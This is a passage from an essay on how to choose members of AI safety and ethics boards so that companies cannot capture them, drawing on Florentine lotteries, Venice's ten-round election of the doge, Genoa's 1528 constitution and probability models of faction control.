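Interest rates on voluntary loans to the city provide some direct evidence of favours. Before 1434 the city paid Medici allies and other lenders about the same rate. In 1440 and 1441 it paid the allies about five percentage points more. The data cover only 159 loans from 28 lenders, and rough estimates of what the whole system cost the city vary too widely to be much use. Still, the lottery had prevented office holders from profiting for a generation, and it appears to have stopped doing so once one side controlled which names went into the draw.

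A simpler check of how concentrated the seats were would have missed the capture, because by the usual measures Florence had become slightly more open. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held no seats since at least 1393 took about a fifth of the seats, and the share of the most successful old family, the Ridolfi, fell from 1.57 to 1.22 percent. Many of the newcomers were rich taxpayers whom the old families had shut out, and Cosimo had made room for them.

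### Who is qualified to judge an AI company

Florence had thousands of eligible men, but far fewer people can tell whether an AI company's monitors would catch a model trying to evade them. As with the official expert panels, many of these people have ties to the companies or hope to join one. They may be honest, but a designer who wants both knowledge and independence has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Each rule for admitting people to the pool strikes a slightly different balance between the two.

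The most open rule is to accept every qualified volunteer, but it lets the faction increase its share of the pool, without breaking a rule or turning anyone away, by getting more of its members to volunteer. If all forty loyalists put their names forward, perhaps because an employer pays for their time, and only sixty of the other 160 people do, the loyalists make up 40 percent of the pool and their chance of a majority rises from 1.7 to 26 percent. Citizens' assemblies have a milder version of this problem. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that organisers draw them from volunteers and have to correct for the skew. Paying members properly would help, as would inviting qualified people individually instead of waiting for them to apply.

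Alternatively, several constituencies could nominate candidates. Universities, professional societies, consumer groups, trade unions and the AI companies could each supply forty names. If only the companies' nominees are loyal to them, the risk is again 1.7 percent, but if the companies can also sway one other constituency, it is again about 26 percent. One obvious way to do so is to fund university research. How much competence the pool loses depends on the nominators, who may prefer a dependable ally to the best engineer they know. Somebody also has to choose the constituencies, and Florence shows that nominations protect very little if another body can strike out names afterwards.

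Excluding people with a conflict of interest is a much stronger measure. Suppose that eighty of the two hundred work for, own shares in or have a grant from an AI company, and that thirty of the forty loyalists are among them. Without those eighty, the loyalists' chance of a majority falls to about one in 7,000. But if sixty of the two hundred have helped build one of the most advanced models, and the rule removes 45 of them, the chance that a nine-member board has nobody with that experience rises from 4 percent to 29 percent. Such a board would have to rely on the company to explain how its models work, which would restore some of the company's influence.

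It seems safer to let people with conflicts of interest give evidence and answer questions, but not vote, than to reserve a few seats for insiders. Reserved seats would bring back the *borsellino*, and the company would probably push for the insiders it preferred. Witnesses with conflicts can still mislead the board, but other witnesses can contradict them.

The exclusion rule can itself be misused to keep out opponents. Under the Medici, notaries turned away many more men for unpaid taxes than before. Most of the increase probably came from better tax records after 1427, but Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that officials rejected some of these men for political reasons. An AI company could similarly argue that a critic who has signed an open letter, or who works for a charity worried about AI, is too biased to serve. So the rule should name particular ties, such as employment, shares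 and funding above a fixed amount, rather than let an official judge whether someone seems impartial.

A cooling-off period is a softer exclusion that lets former employees enter the pool after, say, two years away from the company. Their knowledge goes out of date during the wait, and in AI this happens very quickly. Someone who left two years ago may understand how the company makes decisions but has probably never worked on the model under review. The wait also doesn't remove the conflict of interest from shares they still own, though a designer can separately require them to sell. A shorter wait combined with a compulsory sale might remove more of the conflict and lose less expertise.

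None of these rules excludes a person who merely hopes for a job. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post about research money and AI ethics, gives the example of Adam, a doctoral student who is supposed to advise a team that includes a large technology firm on responsible uses of AI. His colleagues set aside or ignore his ethical arguments. Adam is invented, though loosely based on published research, so he isn't evidence of how often this happens. But someone in his position might learn which objections to leave out, because he has a career ahead of him in a field where the same few firms pay for much of the work.

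Caps per employer let insiders in but limit how many can serve together. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, allows at most two voting members of its nominating committee to share an employer. On a nine-member board, this limit would stop any one company's staff from forming a majority, with little loss of expertise if several employers have people with the right skills. But three companies that want the same lenient rule could together hold six seats. For some questions, an industry-wide cap of two or three seats would make more sense than a cap per company. A cap per funder is harder to administer but covers ties that an employer cap misses, since several apparently separate research groups may depend on one donor.

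### Drawing from a shortlist

Some writers want to combine a lottery with careful selection for expertise. *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023) proposes "qualified informed lotteries" for the ethics boards of companies and public bodies. The two-step model joins selection by lot with bottom-up deliberation among stakeholders, as in citizens' assemblies. It is meant to reduce the industry's influence and make it harder for companies to use ethics boards for show.

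*Die Rationalität des qualifizierten Losverfahrens* (Frey, Osterloh and Rost, 2021) defines a "qualified" lottery as one in which someone first carefully shortlists suitable candidates and a random draw then chooses among them. The paper defended a Swiss proposal to appoint the country's highest judges this way. Voters rejected the proposal by about two to one later in the month the paper appeared. Under the proposal, a commission appointed by the government would have decided who could enter the draw.

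The general case for the method is fairly good. Osterloh and Frey (2019), in *Dealing With Randomness*, argue that controlled lotteries work against corruption and let outsiders in. Frey, Osterloh and Rost (2023), in *The rationality of qualified lotteries*, add that they can increase diversity and reduce bias. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, recommend mixing competitive selection with chance to keep leaders from becoming overconfident. Preselection answers the objection that a lottery might put someone incompetent in charge.

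Florence used what was effectively a qualified lottery, and it seems to have worked until the late 1420s. Surnames made little difference, and holding office had no detectable effect on wealth. So preselection doesn't always ruin a lottery. But during that period, rival families shared control of the scrutiny, and the bags kept names from earlier scrutinies. When a single group gained control of preselection, the draw gave that group's opponents hardly any protection.

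An AI company's ethics board would start out closer to the second situation. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) calls the appointment of the first members particularly important. Google's appointment of two controversial members to an early ethics board led to internal petitions to remove them and contributed to the board's failure. One option in the paper is for the company's directors to appoint the first members. If the directors draw up the shortlist instead, they no longer choose each member but still decide what kind of member the board gets. In the opening example, that was enough for a 77 percent chance of a friendly majority.

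The same guide argues that a board would be more independent if it appointed its own later members, but this arrangement resembles the Florentine practice of letting office holders run the scrutiny. Consulting stakeholders doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The public can suggest candidates for Meta's Oversight Board, but the people suggested have no right to be considered.

"Qualified informed lotteries" could still be a real improvement if the company had no part in the qualifying step. A separate authority could publish the requirements and admit everyone who met them. Where a requirement called for judgement, a small group drawn from another profession could decide, with a different group each time. The requirements would have to be fairly crude, so some mediocre people would get in and some excellent ones would not. That is acceptable where the alternative is to let the company's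 friends decide what counts as excellent.

### Warning signs and audits

Florence left several clues that an auditor of an AI pool could look for:

- Somebody rebuilds the list from nothing, especially just after a crisis or a change of leadership.
- One part of the pool has its own rules. Notaries had to draw fewer names from the *borsellino* than from the ordinary purse to find someone eligible, and Brown University Library takes this as a sign that officials had vetted the names beforehand.
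- The list contains many people who cannot serve. Under the Medici, the bags held more names of men below the minimum age, apparently because families wanted to show that their sons belonged to the future elite. Whatever the motive, padding makes a pool look larger than it is.
- Records are missing at awkward moments. The register has no names for the Signoria chosen in October 1433, just after Cosimo's exile, or for the one chosen in October 1434, just after his return. Somebody may have filled the seats by hand on both occasions, which would mean that both factions did it.
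- Members or their employers start to get better terms from the organisation they oversee.

An auditor can't learn much from the panel alone. Even from the full pool of two hundred, a fair draw gives the forty loyalists four or more of the nine seats about 8 percent of the time, so a panel with four of them isn't proof of tampering. An AI board may hold only one draw a year, too few for a test like the Florentine surname test, which used tens of thousands.

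The list of applicants is far more informative. Suppose eighty people with industry ties and eighty without them apply, and the authority admits sixty of the first group and forty of the second. If admission had nothing to do with those ties, a gap this large would occur about once in a thousand times. The gap might still have an innocent explanation, such as better qualifications, so the auditor should remove names and employers from a sample of applications and ask outsiders to judge them again. This review is possible only if the authority keeps the rejected applications and the reasons for each rejection, which Florence's registers of draws did not include.

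Publishing the pool before the draw would let journalists and rival companies look for undeclared ties, though bribers would also learn whom to approach. A fixed timetable for renewing the list would make it harder to delay or rush a scrutiny for advantage. The authority could replace a third of the names every two years, so that a faction would have to win three rounds of admissions to control the whole pool. Some experts' knowledge would be out of date by the end of their six years, but this is probably tolerable for a body that can call witnesses.

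Even a careful audit will miss private hopes and friendships, so the designer should choose a board size that protects against a larger faction than the declared ties suggest.

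## Alternating lots and votes in Venice and Genoa

After settling on a pool, a designer still has to decide how to select a board from it. The simplest way is a single draw. At the other extreme, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose each doge, its head of state, in ten rounds of lots and votes. Genoa adopted a similar mixture in 1528, with much worse results.

### The ten rounds

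The first round involved every member of Venice's Great Council, the assembly of the ruling families, who was at least thirty years old. There were about 480 of these men in 1268. Each later round belonged to a smaller group of electors, or college. Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyse the procedure as if it were a computer protocol and list the rounds as follows:

| Round | Who takes part | What happens | Approvals needed |
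|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council | A lottery picks 30 | – |
| 2 | The 30 | A lottery keeps 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 | They elect 40 | 7 |
| 4 | The 40 | A lottery keeps 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 | They elect 25 | 9 (or 8) |
| 6 | The 25 | A lottery keeps 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 | They elect 45 | 7 |
| 8 | The 45 | A lottery keeps 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 | They elect 41 | 9 |
| 10 | The 41 | They elect the doge | 25 |

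In the voting rounds, electors approved or rejected each name and could approve as many as they liked. Anyone with enough approvals joined the next college, and if too few people qualified, the electors voted again. No college could contain two members of the same family, so a family with thirty men on the Great Council could have at most one seat among the nine or the forty-one, the same as a family with one man on the Council.

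The sources disagree about how many approvals the fifth round required. Mowbray and Gollmann give nine out of twelve. Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, a translated account of the 1268 election, gives eight. *Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524/Governanti di Venezia, 1332-1524* (O'Connell, Kohl and colleagues, 2009), which is based on work in the Venetian archives, also gives eight, so that number seems more likely. The difference matters a little, because Mowbray and Gollmann noticed that every threshold before the final round was three quarters of the college, rounded up. At that level, even four smaller factions together cannot outvote the largest one. With a threshold of eight out of twelve, factions of three, three and two can outvote a faction of four.

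### What the rounds were for

The chronicle describes the first election under these rules in some detail but gives no reasons for the rules. Each member of the Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls each contained a slip of parchment marked "Lector", meaning elector. The thirty men who drew these swore an oath and stayed in a room in the palace while everyone else left. Whenever a college had agreed on new names, officials brought those men to the palace, where a boy drew the lots for the next round. The smaller colleges voted in a separate chamber.

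Later writers have had to infer the procedure's purpose, and they see the lots as a defence against early bribery. Keeping the electors in the palace presumably helped too, since a man named in one round had little chance to meet a briber before the next draw, which might well send him home. The fourth-round draw removed 28 of the 40 men elected in the third. An AI authority could copy this confinement fairly easily, because electors drawn by lot could choose a review board in a weekend without leaving the building.

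The votes let electors consider merit, and the high thresholds forced factions to bargain. A faction with six of the nine seats in the third round still could not fill the next college alone. In theory its opponents could have withheld their votes indefinitely, although no election of a doge ever stalled.

Venice seems to have arrived at its number of electors by trial and error. Under rules used in 1178, an assembly chose four electors, who chose forty others, each approved by at least three of the four. The forty then elected the doge by majority. In 1229 their vote tied and the election was decided by lot, after which Venice increased the forty to forty-one.

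Nobody knows why there were as many as ten rounds, when a seven-round version would have worked almost identically. Lines, an earlier writer on the procedure, looked for a logic behind the numbers and finally attributed them to "the whims of Zorzi", who may have designed it. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the first two rounds were both lotteries because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn and thirty are much easier. They also think the complexity had value as a ceremony, in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result.

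Their most speculative suggestion is that the 25-vote threshold in the last round was meant to work together with the limit of one seat per family. Venetians traditionally counted 24 families as the founders of the city. Under that limit, the founding families could hold at most 24 of the 41 seats, so a doge needed at least one vote from another family.

### Angling for votes

Every doge elected from 1423 to 1523 had sat on the final college of forty-one, so ambitious men wanted a seat on it. The eleven electors who named the forty-one in the ninth round could not name themselves. According to O'Connell and colleagues, anyone who hoped to reach the forty-one therefore tried to stay out of the forty-five, from which the eleven were drawn by lot. The eleven were in effect choosing the candidates, who then elected one of themselves. An AI authority could prevent this by barring all electors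 from the board they elect. It would also have to let people decline to be electors, because otherwise a faction could disqualify a strong candidate by making them an elector.

Venice had about 450 ordinary offices to fill at the end of the fourteenth century and over a thousand a hundred years later. Rando, in *Voces, texerae, manus*, describes a shorter procedure for filling them that combined lots and votes. Lotteries picked between two and four committees of nine, whose members each nominated a candidate for an office. Nominees who won two thirds of their committee's votes went before the Great Council, which chose among them by secret ballot.

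Venetian law banned campaigning and required nobles to vote for the worthiest man instead of a relative, client or friend. They campaigned anyway, and the Venetians called it *broglio*. *The language of the "Broglio" between official discourse and informal practices* (Harivel 2017) explains that the word covered asking for votes, exchanging them and even thanking the people who had voted for you. The ban on thanks makes sense because a winner who thanks his voters in public also shows other electors that he remembers who supported him.

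A lottery at the start did not stop this sort of behaviour. In 1319 lawmakers complained about the undignified things men did to be chosen, in a passage about the electors who picked members of the Great Council. Over the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries the city passed many measures against abuse, including attendance lists and a rule keeping people without a vote away from the ballot. The number of measures suggests that the problem persisted, but it doesn't show how often *broglio* changed a result. Historians disagree about how bad it was. Donald Queller saw it as proof of a corrupt nobility, while Rando finds his approach moralising and wants to read the evidence alongside newer work on the history of corruption.

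Francesco Foscari, an underdog, was elected doge in 1423 after his approvals rose from 17 out of 41 in the ninth ballot of the final college to 26 in the tenth, one more than he needed. People claimed that his supporters had spent the earlier ballots voting for a candidate nobody wanted, which drew other electors to Foscari, perhaps as the lesser evil, and that his supporters then suddenly switched to him. The jump of nine votes fits this claim, but it would also fit an ordinary bargain or a rush to join the likely winner.

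The trick would have been easier if the electors were still voting on the candidates one at a time, as the 1268 rules required. When electors vote on all the candidates at once, they have less reason to pretend, because they can approve a weak favourite without helping someone they dislike. Venice later switched to simultaneous voting, but the date is uncertain, and Mowbray and Gollmann only presume it was after 1423. An AI authority that uses approval votes should vote on all the candidates at once.

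Foscari stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge. Knapton, Law and Smith (2014), in *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance*, summarise Dennis Romano's research on the rivalry between the Foscari and the Loredan, whose admiral Pietro Loredan had been the favourite to become doge in 1423. After several political trials, the Council of Ten worried that the accused or their relatives would take revenge in court, so it disqualified them from cases involving the men who had tried the accused. It kept extending the rule to more relatives, but cut it back severely in 1458 because the exclusions risked hardening the factions. Conflict-of-interest rules on an AI board could have the same effect if they classed everybody in a small field as a friend or enemy of a company.

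### Whether it kept families out

At first glance, the 1268 rules seem to have made it harder for one family to hold on to the dogeship. Of the 75 doges elected under these rules, only two came from the same family as their immediate predecessor, and both were the predecessor's brother. Of the 43 earlier doges, seven had followed a member of their own family, six of them their father.

But the ten rounds can't have caused most of this change. Early doges could appoint a co-regent, who was effectively their heir, until Venice abolished the practice in the mid-eleventh century. No doge came from his predecessor's family between then and 1268. A fairer comparison is therefore between the two centuries before the new procedure, which had no family successions, and the five centuries after it, which had two. The many rounds may have helped to stop the old habit from returning, as Mowbray and Gollmann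 suggest, but these figures aren't evidence that they did.

Two successions within the same family are also about what chance would produce. The 75 doges had only 44 surnames. If each of those 44 families had had an equal chance in every election, two or more such successions would have been slightly more likely than not. If all 206 ruling families of the late thirteenth century had had an equal chance, the probability would have been only 5 percent. So the sitting doge's family had no visible advantage over the other families that produced doges, but most ruling families had no real chance of winning.

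The count also misses families that returned after a short gap. The first doge elected under the new rules, Lorenzo Tiepolo, was the son of an earlier doge. Pietro Mocenigo became doge in 1474 and Giovanni Mocenigo in 1478, with only one doge between them. Families could also be allies without sharing a surname. *What is a good doge?* (2022) maps marriages between doges' families and their wives' families, and finds a connected core surrounded by small separate clusters. A ban on two members of one family does not stop two families joined by marriage from each taking a seat.

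Some of the protection came from the office itself, since an office with limited powers and a short expected term is less worth capturing, however its holder is chosen. The doge had to pay state expenses himself, and strict laws kept him from profiting from his position. Doges served for a median of six years after 1268, compared with eleven before, apparently because electors preferred old men for a lifelong job.

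### The closed Council

In 1297 Venice "closed" the Great Council by settling which families belonged to it. Baronchelli, Ricciuti and Viale (2023), in *Elite persistence in medieval Venice after the Black Death*, explain that the closing at first made the Council larger. Families newly rich from trade had been pressing for political recognition, and many of them got in. Molinari (2025), in *An analysis of colleganza contracts in the Republic of Venice*, finds that families were more likely to gain admission if they had been active in trading partnerships and well connected through them. The laws that made up the closing were passed between 1282 and 1323, and later laws tightened it. Once it was complete, membership depended largely on birth.

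The closing of the Council largely confined the dogeship to families that already had a seat in 1297. These families produced 70 of the 75 doges, although more than a fifth of them had died out by 1400. Of the 532 families that sat on the Council between 1297 and 1797, the three hundred or more that joined after the closing produced only five doges, though the later a family joined, the fewer elections it had a chance to win. More than a third of the doges came from 13 of the 24 founding families.

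People outside the Council had no vote at any stage, and their exclusion affected more than the choice of doge. Over the next two centuries, the families that had been powerful before 1297 used marriage alliances to monopolise the galley trade, and inequality in the city rose sharply.

The Black Death, which killed between 40 and 60 percent of the city's population in 1348, offers a test of how firmly the leading families held on to office. Baronchelli, Ricciuti and Viale (2025) link each family to the offices its members won before and after the plague. They find that more families held office afterwards, and that those at the top mostly stayed there, though some lost ground and others rose. The earlier working paper version of the study compares the ten years before the plague with four years after it, and counts 102 families in office before and 171 after. Seven of the ten families with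 the widest spread of offices before the plague were still in the top ten afterwards.

The increase from 102 to 171 families may partly reflect better records. According to *The Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524* (Kohl, Mozzato and O'Connell 2009), the guide to the database behind the study, the main series of election registers begins only in 1349. The persistence of the leading families is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because a family with fifty adult men will win more offices than a family with three even in a fair system. Still, frequent lotteries among the electors did not break up the leading group, even after a disaster that killed about half the city's people.

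### Genoa's attempt at balance

Genoa's ruling class was more sharply divided, between the *nobili*, the older ruling families, and the *popolari*, who had come to power later. The two sides traditionally shared most offices equally. After a revolt led by Andrea Doria in 1528, a new constitution abolished both names. It put all the noble families into 28 clans called *alberghi*, most of which had members from both sides, and gave every clan an equal share of the seats. In practice, people still distinguished between old and new nobles.

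Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, reconstructs the rules. The doge now served for two years and sat in a senate with eight governors. The procurators, most of whom were former governors, advised them. Electing a doge took these steps:

1. A lottery drew a great council of 400 nobles from 28 bags, with 14 or 15 from each clan.
2. Each governor and procurator who was ineligible to become doge named 28 nobles, one per clan. A lottery reduced all these names to 28.
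3. These 28, together with the officials who had made the nominations, elected four candidates and another 28 nobles. Both votes required two thirds.
4. A lottery took 28 people from the two groups of 28. They joined the same officials and cut the list of candidates, which now also included the eligible governors and procurators, to four. This again required two thirds.
5. The great council chose one of the four by simple majority.

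Under this procedure, a group with a narrow majority of the nobility was very likely to win a majority of the great council, even though the procedure looks about as careful on paper as the Venetian one. When Molinari simulated the draw using the membership lists of 1528, the new nobles made up only 53 percent of the nobility but won a majority of the council at least 95 percent of the time. If everyone still waiting for approval had been admitted, the new nobles would have had 61 percent of the names and a practically certain majority.

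The main reason is the size of the draw, which picked 400 people out of about 2,000, so luck had little effect on the result. On a nine-member panel, a group with 47 percent of the names wins a majority about 43 percent of the time. In a council of 400, the old nobles would have won a majority less than 9 percent of the time, even if all the names had been in a single bag.

Giving each clan the same 14 or 15 seats tilted the result a little further toward the new nobles and left the big old families underrepresented. Five clans contained only new nobles, who were therefore sure of about 70 seats. The Spinola clan had 227 members, 200 of them old nobles, and its proportional share would have been about 45 seats.

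The great council then turned a small majority into nearly total control, because it made appointments by simple majority. Each year's council elected four of the eight governors, so a side that controlled two councils in a row could take all eight seats. The new nobles would have done so at least 91 percent of the time. The old nobles' only real protection was the two-thirds majority required for most other decisions in the great council and the senate. This gave them a veto in the great council, but not over appointments, which were that council's main business.

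These figures rest on the assumption that each side always voted together and agreed on a single candidate. Molinari defends this for the early sixteenth century, when party rivalries were stronger than rivalries between families. The simulation also describes what the rules allowed, but within a few years the Genoese had an unwritten agreement that kept results more balanced. The dogeship would alternate between old and new nobles, and each half-yearly election would produce one governor from each side. When somebody ignored the agreement, political turmoil followed. A revision in 1547 replaced some of the lotteries with votes, which caused new tensions. In 1576 Genoa abolished the system of 28 clans and adopted voting rules that lasted until 1797.

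The rules can't explain the whole difference between Venice and Genoa, because Venice was also lucky to have no permanent split between two parties of nearly equal size. But two contrasts in the rules seem important. Venice drew small colleges by lot and required large majorities in them, which gave a minority some chance of winning and a better chance of having to be consulted. Venice also applied its limit to families, the groups it most feared, whereas Genoa balanced the seats between clans but its nobles voted by party.

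### A safety board of industry insiders

Suppose ten AI companies each put twenty engineers into a pool of two hundred, and a Venetian procedure chooses a nine-member safety board from it. The ban on two members of one family becomes a ban on two employees of one company. Venice had more than two hundred families, so it could fill a college of 45 without repeating one. With only ten companies, the same ban would limit a college to ten members, and larger colleges would need a looser cap per employer.

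Like any cap on members per employer, the procedure would still keep one company from filling the board with its own people. The largest company would then find it hard to get rules passed that only it could afford to follow. Smaller companies have good reason to want this protection, as the lesser families of Venice did.

The procedure would offer no protection on matters where the ten companies agree. They might all want to keep accidents confidential, for example, or to avoid expensive tests before release. People who already agree can easily reach a threshold of seven votes in nine, and holding ten rounds instead of one would not bring in an outsider.

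Adding outsiders to the pool would not be enough. If they had 47 percent of the names and a large assembly filled the board by simple majority, the insiders could take almost every seat, as the new nobles could in Genoa. The outsiders would do better if appointments required two thirds of the assembly, or if the rules guaranteed them a fixed share of the board. The Genoese ended up with a fixed share but left it unwritten, so it held only as long as both sides respected it. An AI authority should put the share in writing and, to avoid repeating Florence's experience with the special purse, give the companies no say in who is eligible for those seats.

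## How well lot-and-vote procedures resist manipulation

Venice's ten rounds of lots and votes may have contributed to its long stability, but we can't tell how much from history alone, because we can't rerun the elections under simpler rules. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how the procedure affects a faction's chances of winning, and their method works equally well for a modern board.

### Two factions and three voting rules

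Their model divides the voters into two factions, each with its own candidate, and nobody changes sides. In a voting round, a faction with enough approvals fills the next college with as many of its own people as it can. If neither faction has enough, they split the next college in proportion to their numbers in the current one. The last college decides by simple majority. The model leaves out the rule against two members of one family because data on family sizes are lacking.

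Under these assumptions, the outcome depends heavily on how many of the nine electors left after the second round belong to each faction. A faction with seven of the nine can fill the next college, and if it has at least 43 members, it is certain to win whatever the later lots. It can then take all but two of the places in the college of 45, so any eleven people drawn from that college include at least nine of its members, enough to supply the nine votes needed in the ninth round. A faction with two or fewer of the nine has lost, because the other side has at least seven. For a faction with three to six, the result depends on the later lots. It wins about 20 percent of the time with three, 39 percent with four, 61 percent with five and 80 percent with six.

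If $q$ is the faction's share of a large electorate and $a_i$ is its chance of winning once it has $i$ of the nine electors, then

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i \binom{9}{i} q^i (1-q)^{9-i}$$

A faction with 30 percent of the voters gets exactly three of the nine electors in 27 percent of draws, four in 17 percent, five in 7 percent and six in 2 percent. Its overall chance of winning is about 19 percent, found by multiplying each of these figures by the chance of winning with that many electors, then adding the results to the 0.4 percent of draws that give it seven or more.

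Mowbray and Gollmann compare this with two simpler rules, a majority vote of the whole electorate and a random ballot. In a random ballot, every voter writes down a name, an official draws one ballot, and the person named on it wins. The table adds a fourth rule, in which a single draw picks nine electors who decide by majority.

| Faction's share of voters | Majority vote of everyone | Nine drawn electors, majority vote | Doge procedure | Random ballot |
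|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 80% |

Because the Doge procedure gives a minority some chance of winning, a majority can't be certain of winning, so the safest rule depends on the threat. If a company has a few dozen loyalists among several hundred specialists, it gains nothing from a vote of all the specialists, and any lottery improves its position. If most of the specialists depend on the same few companies for their income, those companies win control of the board every time under a vote but sometimes lose it under a lottery.

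The same trade-off appears in resilience, the share of voters an attacker must corrupt to reach a given chance of success. For a 10 percent chance, the attacker needs 10 percent of the voters under a random ballot, about 23 percent under the Doge procedure and just over half under majority rule. For a 90 percent chance, the figures are 90 percent, about 77 percent and still just over half. Mowbray and Gollmann had computer networks in mind, where one security flaw can give an attacker control of most of the machines. In AI oversight, the equivalent might be a grant programme that pays most of the people qualified to judge.

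They also asked how large a faction its members would want. Suppose the winner divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority rule, the best faction to join has just over half the voters, because a larger one splits the reward further. Under a random ballot, smaller factions are always better for their members. Under the Doge procedure with 480 voters, the best size is 357, or about three quarters. The procedure thus encouraged ambitious Venetians to build broad alliances. That is probably good for a republic, but less so for a safety board if the allies are rival AI companies with a common interest in weak rules.

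### Bargaining and extra rounds

A minority can gain something even when its candidate loses. If neither faction has seven of the first nine electors, the two have to negotiate over the next college. With 480 voters, this deadlock is more likely than not once the minority has 138 supporters, or about 29 percent. The figure is fairly robust because it depends only on the first draw and the seven-vote threshold, not on what the factions do afterward.

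Whether forced bargaining is good depends on who is bargaining. Molinari argues that it promotes consensus where opponents can work together, but could lead to civil war where clans are hostile enough. He points out that Genoa more than once had to bring in an outside authority to restore order. On an AI board, the more mundane danger is that three electors loyal to a company could offer to end a deadlock in return for seats for one or two of its allies.

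Adding rounds raises the minority's chance of winning. A lottery does not change a faction's share on average, but a faction with 40 percent of the last college loses the final majority vote, and extra rounds give the minority more chances to gain a majority by luck before that vote. The gain from adding rounds shrinks quickly, and Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that a twelve-round procedure would hardly differ from the ten-round one.

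They also found a shorter version with seven rounds. A lottery draws nine electors, who elect a college of 45, each of whom needs seven approvals. A second lottery reduces the 45 to nine, who elect a new college of 45 in the same way. These two steps are repeated to form a third college, which chooses the winner. A faction's chance of winning is always within a tenth of a percentage point of its chance under the original procedure.

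In the shorter version, each extra pair of rounds raises a 30 percent faction's chance of winning, but by less each time. The faction would win 10 percent of the time if the first college of 45 chose the winner, 16 percent if the second did, and 19 percent if the third did. A fourth college would add less than one percentage point.

Uckelman and Uckelman, in *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections*, repeat an older explanation that Venice wanted a system too complicated to corrupt. The close match between the two versions counts against this, at least for the last few rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann call the complexity "security theatre", a term for visible precautions that reassure people without making them safer. They don't mean it as a criticism, because the long ritual bound the nobles to the result and reassured Venice's customers and trading partners that the city would stay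 stable. For computer systems, they recommend the seven-round version, with published proofs of its security to provide the reassurance. An AI authority should probably do the same, since people who already distrust it could easily take an elaborate ceremony for a cover-up.

### Why a minority never gets more than its share

Mowbray and Gollmann computed particular cases. Molinari proves general results for a simpler procedure, in which a lottery draws $c$ electors from an assembly and a candidate needs $t$ of their votes to win. Venice adopted almost exactly this method in 1273 to elect its magistrates, with nine electors and six votes needed to win. Molinari again considers two factions, and assumes that if neither has $t$ votes, they negotiate and each gets its way with a probability equal to its share of the electors.

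The first result is that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly. Suppose for a moment that every group of electors settled the matter by negotiation. The minority's chance would then equal its average share of the electors, which is its share $\mu$ of the assembly. The voting threshold changes this in two ways:

- When the minority has only $x$ electors, and $x$ is at most $c-t$, the majority can win outright. The minority gets nothing instead of a chance of $x/c$, so it loses $x/c$.
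- When the numbers are reversed and the minority has $c-x$ electors, it wins outright instead of with a chance of $(c-x)/c$. It gains $x/c$.

The loss and the gain are the same size, but the loss is more common, because a minority in the assembly is more likely to draw a few electors than many. If $p_x$ is the chance that it draws exactly $x$, its overall chance of winning is

$$w = \mu - \sum_{x=0}^{c-t} \frac{x}{c}\,(p_x - p_{c-x})$$

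No term in the sum is negative, so $w$ can't exceed $\mu$.

The second result, that a higher threshold never lowers the minority's chance and generally raises it, follows from the same formula, because raising $t$ by one removes a term from the sum. Under unanimity, only the term for $x=0$ remains, and it is zero, so the minority's chance equals its share. With nine electors and a faction holding 20 percent of a large assembly, the faction's chance is 2 percent when five votes are enough, 4 percent for six, 10 percent for seven, 17 percent for eight and 20 percent for nine.

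These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that a seven-vote rule almost never lets a 20 percent faction force a decision through. Nearly all of the 10 percent comes from deadlocks that the faction then wins in negotiation, and that share would disappear if a deadlock left the seat empty.

Under a supermajority rule without a lottery, a minority's chance of winning jumps once it is large enough to block the majority. If the whole assembly votes and a candidate needs four fifths of the votes, a minority with exactly 20 percent has no chance, because the majority has the four fifths it needs. A minority with 21 percent can block the majority and, under the same assumption about negotiation, wins 21 percent of the time. Drawing the electors by lot smooths out this jump. A very small minority then does best with a small group of electors, since it can't fill many places in a large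 one. With a single elector, the procedure becomes a random ballot. For a minority close to half the assembly, a larger group helps if the threshold is high and hurts if it is low.

### Honest voting and chance

In both models, voters have only two candidates, so they have no reason to vote for the one they like less. With three or more candidates, voters may gain by voting for someone other than their favourite. Suppose four of nine electors favour Anna, three favour Boris and two favour Carla, and whoever has the most votes wins. If Carla's supporters prefer Boris to Anna, they can elect him by voting for him instead of Carla.

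Adding chance to a voting rule can remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, but only if the rule takes a very restricted form. Gibbard (1977) proved this in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* for rules in which each voter ranks all the candidates, without ties, and the rankings determine each candidate's probability of winning. He calls a rule strategy-proof if no voter could ever improve their expected result by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others do and however strongly the voter feels about each candidate. Every strategy-proof rule is a lottery among rules of two kinds: those in which only one voter's ballot affects the outcome, and those in which only two fixed candidates can win.

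The random ballot is a lottery among rules of the first kind. In a lottery among rules of the second kind, an official could draw two names from a hat and let everyone vote between them. Voters gain nothing by voting dishonestly there either, but both names may belong to poor candidates. If there are at least three candidates, and a strategy-proof rule must also never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival, it has to pick one voter at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and elect that voter's first choice.

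A random ballot can pass over a compromise that everyone would accept. Suppose half the electors want an industry veteran and would hate a campaigner, and the other half feel the opposite. All of them would be almost as happy with a university engineer as with their favourite. Everyone would prefer the engineer to a coin toss between the other two, but a random ballot never picks the engineer because the engineer is nobody's first choice. Gibbard also showed that a strategy-proof rule which never produces a lottery that everyone would happily exchange for another must make the same voter dictator every time.

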